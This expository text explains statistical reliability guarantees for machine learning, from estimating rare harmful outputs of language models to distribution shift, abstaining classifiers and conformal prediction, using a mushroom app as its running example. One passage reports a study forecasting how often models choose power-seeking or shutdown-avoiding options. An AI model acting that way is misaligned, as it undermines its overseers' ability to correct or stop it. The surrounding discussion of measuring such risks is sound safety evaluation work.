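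Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with extrapolation on three very small language models. Each model read a random string, such as a jumble of English words, and predicted the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton first measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings, then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

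Two importance-sampling methods searched for strings likely to produce the token, then weighted the results. A third method recorded the model's internal state on ordinary strings, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined every first part with every second part, so it didn't have to find a string that produced the token. From 65,536 runs it could form about 4.3 billion artificial states and count how many would produce the token. This is like combining the caps from 100 photographs with the stems from 100 others to get 10,000 mushrooms. The resulting frequencies are right only if caps and stems vary independently.

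Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But importance sampling relies on finding inputs that fail, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

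*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how these methods fail. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts of a model's state need not be independent. The paper also criticises Wu and Hilton's original scoring, which adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone using the method in practice wouldn't know those probabilities.

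Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one internal state in ten comes within a certain distance of producing the token, and one in ten of those comes closer still, nine such steps reach a probability of 10^−9. At each step, the method keeps the states closest to the target and generates variations on them. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. It usually did better than recombination when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but recombination could do better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger, because it tended to overestimate.

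Even the measurements of the true probabilities were uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives the measured value a standard error of about 48%. All these experiments tested a single output token from models with at most four layers, run on random text, whereas the failures that worry developers are usually long answers or series of actions. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

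Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. For each request, they sampled from an altered model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from plain sampling would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

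They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities far below one in 10,000, where plain sampling is least useful. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

An accurate estimate of how likely a model is to answer one request harmfully may not apply to the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the models' training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for one request, but 19% for a paraphrase of that request. Developers who test only one wording can misjudge this probability by a factor of 100,000 or more.

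### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They estimated the elicitation probability of each test query and extrapolated the trend in the ten highest.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third while the number of queries rose tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In Jones and colleagues' notation, *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, and the assumption is that

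−ln( −ln *Q*(*n*) )

rises in a straight line with ln *n*. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this, because the largest values in many kinds of random data follow one of a few standard patterns.

The tests of these forecasts used queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances and several versions of Claude from 2024. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating and judging many answers. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for the worst query, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest.

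The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more. In many of these errors, the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny, so the difference matters little. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

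Jones and colleagues also varied a model's general instructions and forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that these answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The researchers think the method could extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be prohibitively expensive. Because each forecast is fitted to only ten points, it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same population, but people trying to misuse a model can change their queries in response to its answers.

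The zero-failure rule gives much weaker limits, but it requires only independent draws from the right population. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also require the trend to continue beyond the data, as did the bug-fixing curves that Butler and Finelli examined. Developers can use a forecast to decide where to look for problems before release, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a guarantee.

In a similar test, Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were reliable. But a random split of paraphrases puts different wordings of the same request on both sides, so the "unseen" queries were much more like the test queries than a new user's queries would be.

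### Demanding reliability shortens the task

The more reliably a model must succeed, the shorter the tasks it can handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated in May that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours, while the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The first figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

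Many uses need more than 80% reliability. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If we extend a curve through the two estimates to 99% reliability, the task length drops to about four minutes, or less if the first estimate should be above 16 hours. Nobody has measured this, and the curve may not hold that far from the data. To demonstrate 99% reliability by testing, the model would have to complete 299 independent tasks of that length without a failure.

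## Checking that the guarantee covers the inputs in use

The PAC guarantee and the test-set bound apply only to inputs from the population that the developers sampled. Gourdeau (2023) explains in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the PAC guarantee holds for any population, as long as the training examples and the later inputs both come from it. Papernot and colleagues stress that the inputs a system receives in use must also come from that population. Researchers call a difference between the population sampled and the one encountered in use *distribution shift*.

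### When death caps become more common

Suppose a wet autumn raises death caps from 0.1% of users' photographs to 5%, and nothing else changes. If app A still catches every death cap, app B still misses them all, and both do as well as before on the other photographs, their new error rates are

app A: 5% × 0 + 95% × 50/9,990 ≈ 0.48%

app B: 5% × 100% + 95% × 40/9,990 ≈ 5.4%.

The two apps had the same test score, but app B is now wrong about eleven times as often as app A.

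To turn the old population into the new one, we would have to replace 4.9% of the photographs with death caps. This share is the *total variation distance* between the two populations. If the correct labels haven't changed, an error rate can't rise by more than this distance, so an app that started at 0.5% can reach at most 5.4%, which is almost exactly App B's error rate.

The developers can do this calculation without new labels by *reweighting* the old test photographs, as in importance sampling. Each death cap counts 50 times, and every other photograph about 0.95 times. They can also reweight the training sample so that the learning algorithm gives more weight to death caps. For either correction, they have to know the new frequencies, and death caps must look the same as before.

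Reweighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few photographs. App A missed none of the ten death caps, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. A 26% miss rate would add 1.3 percentage points to its new error rate, compared with only 0.03 points at the old frequency.

### New species and new definitions

Reweighting doesn't help with a kind of photograph that the old sample lacks, because there are no examples of it to weight. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans, which may miss the signs of COVID-19. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies fish in videos of the Mediterranean. It will probably fail in the Indian Ocean, where fish of the same families can look quite different.

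Developers can often detect such a shift without labels by training a second rule to tell old photographs from new ones. If it does better than guessing on photographs it was not trained on, the populations differ. But developers can't tell from this whether the app is wrong about the new photographs. If 3% of photographs show unfamiliar species, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3 points higher. To find out, developers need labels for some of the new photographs.

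The correct labels can also change while the photographs stay the same. Suppose doctors discover that a species people have long eaten damages the kidneys. If the species appears in 3% of photographs and the app has always called it edible, the app's error rate rises by 3 percentage points. The old guarantee no longer applies, and comparing old and new photographs cannot detect the change. Developers who hear of the discovery and have recorded the species in each photograph can correct the old labels and recompute the test score. Otherwise, they will learn of the higher error rate only if someone who knows about the discovery labels new photographs.

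### A bound for a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on a rule's error rate in a new population from its error rate in the old one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* in the hypothesis class satisfies

new error rate of *h* ≤ old error rate of *h* + ½*D* + 4√( (2*d* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m* ) + λ.

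*D* measures how much the two populations differ in ways that affect the rules in the class. Any two rules in the class may disagree more often on the old photographs than on the new ones, or less often, and ½*D* is the largest such change in disagreement rate for any pair. The developers estimate *D* from *m* unlabelled photographs from each population. The square root allows for sampling error in that estimate, and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of error rates in the two populations that any single rule in the class achieves.

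The bound follows from comparing *h* with *h*\*, the rule that achieves this lowest total. On new photographs, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*D* higher on new photographs than on old ones, and on old photographs they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error rate of *h* on new photographs is therefore at most its error rate on old ones, plus ½*D*, plus the error rates of *h*\* on old and new photographs.

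λ is the only term in the bound that developers cannot measure without new labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough new labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on the old population. λ matters in the case of the kidney-damaging species, where ½*D* is zero because the photographs have not changed. Any rule must be wrong about that species under either the old labels or the new ones, so λ is at least 3%.

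The bound is also loose. Checklists of 20 features have a VC dimension of 20. For these, with 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each population and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 80 percentage points. With a million photographs from each, it is still almost 10 points.

Ben-David and colleagues had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers in their experiments on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to recognise favourable reviews of products such as books or electronics, then tested them on reviews of clothing. The more easily a simple classifier could tell a product's reviews apart from clothing reviews, the more errors training on that product produced. The mushroom app's developers could use a similar comparison to choose between two sources of training photographs, but not to certify the app for a new country.

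Most later theoretical work has the same problem. Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of results of this kind and mark 16 as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

### Inputs chosen to cause an error

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone who wants the app to be wrong can submit a single misclassified photograph as often as they like, instead of submitting random ones. The error rate on their submissions is then 100%, however low it is for everyone else. Reweighting doesn't help, because the person can change their inputs after the developers correct for them.

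Gourdeau studies a more limited threat, in which someone may change up to ρ (rho) features of a random input. The learned rule must correctly classify every input they could produce. She proves that even when ρ = 1, no nontrivial hypothesis class has a guarantee that holds for every population. This is because two rules can agree on all the inputs in a population but disagree on inputs one feature away, so a learner can't tell from any sample of the population which rule is correct.

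Gourdeau concedes that this proof relies on unnatural populations. But even for checklists, when all descriptions are equally common, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ. Suppose a checklist for chanterelles has ten features. Only one random description in 1,024 passes it, so a sample of 100 has a 91% chance of containing no chanterelles, and the learner would have almost no information about them. Yet about 62% of descriptions have at least five of the features, so someone who can change five could turn any of these into a chanterelle.

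Guarantees are possible if similar inputs have similar probabilities and the number of features that can change grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of features.

### How near the errors are

Very small changes to a picture can make an accurate image classifier wrong. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that this may follow from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. They studied an artificial problem in which the inputs are points spread evenly over two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The rule has to identify which sphere a point is on.

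If a rule classifies a share *p* of the inner sphere correctly, and the sphere has *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ^(−1)(*p*) / √*n*,

where Φ^(−1)(*p*) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability *p*. For 99% accuracy this value is 2.33. With 500 dimensions, the nearest error is therefore at most about 2.33/22.4, or 0.1, away on average. Two random points are typically about 1.4 apart.

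The errors are furthest from other points, on average, when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. On a globe, a point on the equator is about 1.27 radii from the edge of a cap that covers 1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator. A random point's height above the equator varies by only about 1/√500, or 0.045 radii, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of about 0.1 radii, which is close to most other points.

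Reducing the error rate moves the errors away only slowly. Cutting it by a factor of 10,000, to one error in a million, only doubles the limit on the average distance to the nearest error, to about 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained one network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they deliberately searched for errors, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points.

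This nearness hardly matters to ordinary users. If we move every point on the sphere a distance of 0.1 in a random direction along its surface, the points stay evenly spread, so the error rate stays at 1%. Only a few directions lead to the cap, and a person has to search for them.

The result assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, but photographs vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, which allows errors to lie further from a typical input. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits and lay 6.59 units from a random digit on average. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were 1.3 units away. Errors can therefore be about five times as far away as that network's without any improvement in accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues also cite work that made networks more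 robust without reducing their test error.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that makes no errors, and a simpler network in the same study learned such a rule for the spheres after training on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for this problem, using the distances between points, although common methods fail on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain the errors of practical image classifiers by itself. That seems right. A low error rate does not imply that errors are far from typical inputs, but the figure of 0.1 should not be applied to mushrooms.

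### A learner that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues found a guarantee that covers any new population, provided that the rule may abstain. Their learner receives *n* labelled examples from the old population and *n* unlabelled inputs from the new one. It returns a rule and a set of inputs on which the rule will answer. For a class with VC dimension *d*, let

ε\* = √( 8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n* ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

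With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε\* of inputs from the new population and abstains on at most a fraction ε\* of inputs from the old one.

The algorithm first trains a rule in the usual way. It then looks for another rule in the class that also fits all the training examples but disagrees with the trained rule on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees on more than ε\* of the new inputs.

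Suppose all the chanterelles in the training sample were yellow, but some in the new population are white. A checklist without "yellow cap" fits the old examples equally well but classifies the white specimens differently, so the learner abstains on those. The method works because the correct rule also fits every training example. If the trained rule still misclassified more than ε\* of the new inputs on which the learner doesn't abstain, the search would have continued, because the correct rule gives a different label to every misclassified input.

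A version of the guarantee holds even if someone chooses the new inputs after examining the trained rule, as long as the learner receives all of those inputs before it determines where to abstain.

For checklists of 20 features, with δ = 1%, this protection requires about 29 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to get ε\* down to 1%. When the population stayed the same, 1,847 examples were enough for an error rate of 1% by the counting argument. Much of the difference arises because ε\* shrinks roughly with √(*d*/*n*) instead of *d*/*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many examples instead of about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and populations no learner can improve on this rate, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

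They also assume that the correct labels have not changed and that the class contains a perfect rule. If the best rule in the class misclassifies about 0.5% of each population, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the new population and its abstention rate on the old one will both be below 2.5%.

The learner can abstain more often on new inputs than on the old population, by as much as the total variation distance between the two populations. If they have nothing in common, it may abstain on every new input. The 2ε\* limit applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, including those the learner doesn't answer. With ε\* = 1%, a learner that answers only 5% of new inputs could be wrong in 40% of its answers.

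In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested a simplified version of their method on two mixtures. Half the letters were capitals in the first mixture and near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong in the second. The method could achieve low error rates on both while abstaining on few ordinary letters. An earlier abstaining classifier, which did not use the unlabelled test letters, had an error rate of 0.8% on the mixture with capitals and 77% on the one with near-copies.

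### Detecting shift in deployed systems

Developers often can't tell quickly whether a shift has made a deployed system worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a bank may learn that a borrower has defaulted only months after granting the loan, and may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. So developers monitor changes in the inputs, although these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

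Alarms based on inputs can also be false. If death caps rose to 5% of photographs, such an alarm would go off for both mushroom apps, but only app B would have got worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds this weakness in earlier methods and instead tracks how far models disagree on the new inputs, much as Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm does. Its results on hospital data suggest the method could monitor clinical systems.

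An alarm also does not show what caused a shift. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes faults in a system, or in the data sources it depends on, from natural changes outside it. For the app, a phone update that alters colours might need a repair, while autumn might need only new weights.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for a change in the data and, if one is found, testing for a loss of performance. If the first test uses only inputs, the procedure would miss a change in the correct labels, such as the one caused by the discovery about the kidney-damaging species. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that monitors a system's running error rate and raises an alarm when there is enough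 evidence that the rate has risen too far above its original level.

The mushroom app's developers can check recent inputs sooner than a bank can, because an expert can label a photograph within days. If they had 300 random photographs labelled each week, app B would get about 16 of them wrong after the wet autumn, compared with one or two before, so the developers would notice at once. But if a new deadly species made up 0.1% of photographs, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 300 showed it.

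## Asking for more: abstention and guarantees for groups

App B calls every death cap edible and still has an error rate of 0.5%. Its developers can ask for a stronger guarantee without learning anything new about mushrooms. They can let the app refuse to answer, or have it list several possible answers and control how often the list leaves out the right one. Such lists can protect users from a rare species like the death cap, but only if the developers have enough photographs of that species. No method that relies on data alone can give a useful guarantee for each individual photograph.

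### When to refuse an answer

A rule that abstains gives no answer and passes the case on, perhaps to an expert. In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a rule should abstain, assuming its designers know the population completely. If an abstention is a fraction *c* as bad as an error, the best rule gives the most likely label when the chance that this label is wrong is at most *c*, and otherwise abstains.

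For photographs of the two species that look identical from above, the likelier label, "edible", is wrong 30% of the time. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the app should abstain on all of these photographs. They make up 2% of the total, so abstaining on them is as bad as making 0.2 errors per 100 photographs, while guessing "edible" would cause 0.6. The app still can't tell the two species apart, but its answers no longer include this Bayes error.

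Chow's rule needs the exact probability of each label given the photograph, which developers don't have. But a neural network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and developers often make an app abstain when the highest score is below some threshold. The scores may be inaccurate, so developers have to test the resulting app.

They may also find it hard to put a price on an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, in which they choose the highest error rate they will accept among the app's answers and then maximise the share of photographs it answers. The error rate among answers is

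P[ the app answers and is wrong ] / P[ the app answers ].

Researchers call the share of inputs that a rule answers its *coverage*. That word means something else in conformal prediction, so "answer rate" is clearer here.

Suppose the developers of app B fix a threshold before the test, and the app then abstains on 500 of the 10,000 photographs, including 40 of the 50 it would have got wrong. It makes ten errors in 9,500 answers, an error rate of about 0.11%, which is nearly five times lower than before. The test-set bound gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.18%. But the ten remaining errors may be the ten death caps, since app B never abstains on them if it gives them a high score for "edible".

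### Learners that are never wrong when they answer

Some learners abstain without using scores. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan showed in 1988 how a learner could produce a program that, for every input, either gives the correct answer or reports "I don't know". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed a general strategy of this kind. Their learner keeps every rule in the hypothesis class that fits all the training examples. It labels a new input if all these rules agree on its label, and otherwise abstains.

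If the class contains a perfect rule, that rule fits every training example and so always survives. Whenever the survivors agree, they agree with the perfect rule. A misleading sample makes the learner abstain more often but can't make it answer incorrectly, so δ applies only to how often it answers.

Valiant's checklists show how this works. Suppose three features remain on the list after the learner has seen all the chanterelles in the sample: a yellow cap, ridges and a wavy edge. Every surviving checklist consists of some of these three, so a mushroom with all of them is certainly a chanterelle. Suppose the sample also contains a mushroom with a yellow cap and ridges but no wavy edge, labelled "not a chanterelle" by an expert. The correct checklist must then include the wavy edge, so the learner can safely reject any mushroom without one. If a mushroom has ridges and a wavy edge but a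 white cap, some surviving checklists accept it and others don't, so the learner abstains. Valiant's algorithm could be trusted only when it accepted a mushroom, but here some rejections are certain too.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no learner guaranteed to make no errors can answer more often than this one. If two surviving rules disagree about an input, either might be correct, so any answer could be wrong.

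The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing every rule that fits the training examples. It can add the new input to those examples with each label in turn, and check whether some rule in the class still fits. If both labels fit, it abstains. For rules that separate inputs with a straight line, a computer can do this check quickly.

### How seldom such a learner may answer

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer rate is at least

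1 − ( *K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / *m*,

where *m* is the number of training examples and *K* is the number of rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. The counting argument for ordinary learning contained only the logarithm of the number of rules. For checklists of 20 features, this formula requires about 73 million examples for a 99% chance of answering at least 99% of inputs, compared with the 1,847 that an ordinary rule needs for an error rate of 1%.

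The formula covers every class of that size, so it may overstate how many examples checklists need, but they can still need a great many. Suppose every mushroom that users find has exactly ten of the 20 features, with all 184,756 combinations equally common, and the correct checklist has more than ten features, so none of these mushrooms is a chanterelle. An ordinary learner soon answers "no" every time and is always right. The never-wrong learner can't do this, because for any new combination there is a checklist of exactly its ten features, which accepts that combination and rejects all the others. This checklist fits the sample, since the new combination isn't in it, so the learner abstains. With 10,000 examples it answers about 5% of the time, and it needs about 850,000 to reach 99%.

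In an infinite class, the answer rate can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, labelled by a straight line between them. The lines that fit a sample all agree only inside polygons whose corners are training examples. Each arc touches its polygon only at those corners, so any new point lies outside the polygons, and the learner abstains on it however many examples it has. Ordinary learning is still easy here, because a standard bound they quote guarantees, with 99% confidence, that any line that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%.

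This is a worst case. The scientist who diagnoses a disease from a protein level also has an infinite class, but the thresholds that fit her examples disagree only between the highest level she has seen in a patient with the disease and the lowest in one without it. More examples narrow that gap. El-Yaniv and Wiener also guarantee an answer rate above zero for straight-line rules, given enough examples, if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-curve distributions.

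The method does little for the mushroom app. With a suitable choice of weights, a large neural network can fit all its training photographs and still give a new one either label, so the survivors would disagree about almost everything. The argument also fails if a training label is wrong, because that label eliminates the correct rule, and the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer. (The abstaining learner of Goldwasser and colleagues, which handles new populations, has the same weakness.)

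Abstention can still help when no rule in the class is perfect. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that under certain conditions on the population, a learner can match the best rule in the class, including its mistakes, on every input it answers, and abstain less as the sample grows. The learner has to find the rule with the fewest training errors, which may be computationally infeasible, so Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation in practice.

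### Lists that contain the right answer

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any trained rule into a list of possible labels. The rule's developers choose how often the list must contain the correct label.

Suppose the app has to name the species, and the developers want its list of candidates to include the correct species for 99% of photographs. The simplest method is the *split* procedure. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes it for predicting numbers, and *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) explains how to score labels instead.

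1. Train the network on one part of the labelled photographs.
2. Set aside the other *n* photographs, say 10,000, as a *calibration sample*. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its correct species. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Choose α, the share of lists that may omit the correct species. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position *k* as the cut-off, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With α = 1%, *k* is 9,901, so 99 scores lie above the cut-off.
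4. For a new photograph, list every species whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.97, the list contains each species to which the network assigns a probability of at least 3%.

The proof requires only that the calibration photographs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The developers trained the network before they looked at any of these photographs, so the scores are exchangeable too, including the score of the new photograph's correct species, even though nobody knows yet which species that is.

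Suppose that no two scores are equal. If we sorted all *n* + 1 of them, the new score would be equally likely to land in any position. The list omits the correct species only if the new score is above the cut-off, which puts it in position *k* + 1 or later. Therefore

P[ the list contains the correct species ] = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. In the example it is 9,901/10,001, or just over 99%.

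The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network. A bad network produces longer lists than a good one, but they contain the correct species just as often. The proof also doesn't require that the photograph be enough to identify the species. If two species look identical, the list can include both, and a list that contains both an edible and a poisonous species works much like an abstention.

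The 99% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over photographs, so a finished app may do slightly worse. With 10,000 calibration photographs, the difference will rarely exceed 0.2 percentage points. A more common mistake is to assume the 99% also holds for short lists alone. If only 20% of lists name a single species, all the failures could be among them, which would make 5% of those lists wrong.

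### How a 99% guarantee can miss every death cap

The split procedure gives a *marginal guarantee*, which holds on average over the whole population. Death caps are so rare that the app can leave "death cap" off the list for every photograph of one and still meet the 99% target, provided that the lists for other photographs contain the correct species 99.1% of the time. All ten death caps in the calibration sample may be among the 99 photographs with scores above the cut-off. This could easily happen, because a network trained on few death caps may give them low probabilities. Barber and colleagues describe the same problem with a doctor whose predictions are accurate for 95% of patients but may be wrong for everyone under 25.

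*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) reports such a gap in data on 437 steel samples. The model predicted how much repeated stress each steel could withstand, as a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 50 random splits of the data, the ranges contained the true value for 91.8% of steels overall, but for only 75.8% in the quarter with the highest predicted strength, where engineers have the least margin for error. Calibrating each quarter separately brought the rate to between 91.7% and 93.9% in every quarter, but made the ranges 12% wider on average. Scaling each range by the model's likely error gave rates between 87.2% and 94.0% without extra width, but this method has no guarantee for each quarter.

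The mushroom app's developers can calibrate each species separately. For death caps, they sort only the scores of the death caps in the calibration sample and take a cut-off from those. The app then adds "death cap" to a list whenever that label's score is within the cut-off. By the same ranking argument, applied to death caps alone, "death cap" will be on the list for at least 99% of them. This guarantee would still hold in the wet autumn, because it doesn't depend on how common death caps are, only on whether they look the same as those in the calibration sample.

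The guarantee does depend on having enough death caps. The position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, can't exceed *n*, so a useful 99% guarantee takes at least 99 death caps. With only ten, the formula gives position 11, but there are only ten scores. There is then no cut-off, and the app puts "death cap" on every list. That satisfies the guarantee, but the app can't rule out a death cap for someone holding a chanterelle. Ten death caps can support a useful guarantee of at most 10/11, or about 91%.

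With 99 death caps, the bare minimum, the cut-off is the worst of the 99 scores, so a single very dark photograph could put "death cap" on most lists. The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. If many teams each calibrated an app with 99 different death caps, about 37% of the apps would list "death cap" for fewer than 99% of death caps, and 5% would list it for fewer than 97%. A team that wants to be 95% confident of reaching 99% needs 299 death caps, as in the zero-failure rule.

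### Why each single photograph is out of reach

A user would rather have a guarantee for the photograph she has just taken than for an average over other people's. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee this for every population. Those results concern predicted numbers. They show that any method with such a guarantee must give ranges whose average length is infinite at almost every input whose own probability is zero. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a proof that also covers lists of labels.

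Suppose there are 100 possible species. For any one photograph, we can imagine a second population that is identical to the real one except that each species is equally likely to be correct for that photograph. Because the photograph is too improbable to appear in any sample, samples from the two populations look exactly alike. A method that learns only from samples must therefore list the same species for this photograph, on average, in both populations.

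In the second population, a list of ten species has a 10% chance of containing the correct one, so a list must have 99 species on average to contain it 99% of the time. The list must then be just as long in the real population, even if the photograph plainly shows a fly agaric. A method that ignored the photograph could do as well by listing all 100 species 99% of the time and none otherwise.

Tibshirani and colleagues derive this from the theory of statistical tests. A conformal list contains each label for which a test fails to reject the hypothesis that the new example, with that label attached, is exchangeable with the old ones. The guarantee limits how often the test rejects the correct label, and the list is short only if the test often rejects wrong ones. For a single unseen input, the data are not enough to distinguish the real population from one with random labels, so the test can't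 reject wrong labels more often than the guarantee allows it to reject the correct one.

The proof strictly requires each photograph to have a probability of zero, but a phone can take only a finite number of different pictures. The argument barely changes if the picture is merely very unlikely to be in the sample. The argument doesn't apply to a short description that appears many times, because developers can count how often each label goes with it.

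Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the class contains a perfect rule, so their learner is right about every input it answers. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook prediction range for linear regression also holds at each input if the data follow a linear trend with bell-curve errors of constant spread. The mushroom app's developers could assume that similar photographs usually show the same species, but they would have to specify how similar, and death caps have edible lookalikes.

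Barber and colleagues also considered the compromise of guaranteeing an error rate for every group above a certain size. Developers can get this by setting a much stricter error rate for all photographs together. If at most 0.001% of all lists omit the correct species, then in any group that makes up 0.1% of photographs, at most 1% of lists omit it. This takes at least 99,999 calibration photographs and produces very long lists. When the prediction is a number, Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. The demand is still too strong, because "every group" includes sets of inputs that nobody could describe.

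### Groups that developers can protect

Developers can get useful guarantees for groups they choose in advance. If the groups don't overlap, developers can calibrate the rule separately for each one. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, warn that with a moderate-sized sample, dividing the inputs too finely leaves too few examples in each group to be informative.

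Groups often overlap, as when a photograph shows a young mushroom in poor light. Barber and colleagues compute a cut-off for each group, then apply the most cautious cut-off from the groups an input belongs to. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the predictions are informative only if the collection is simple, meaning its VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in its smallest groups. Lee and Ren describe a later method by Gibbs and colleagues that handles a finite collection of overlapping groups at once.

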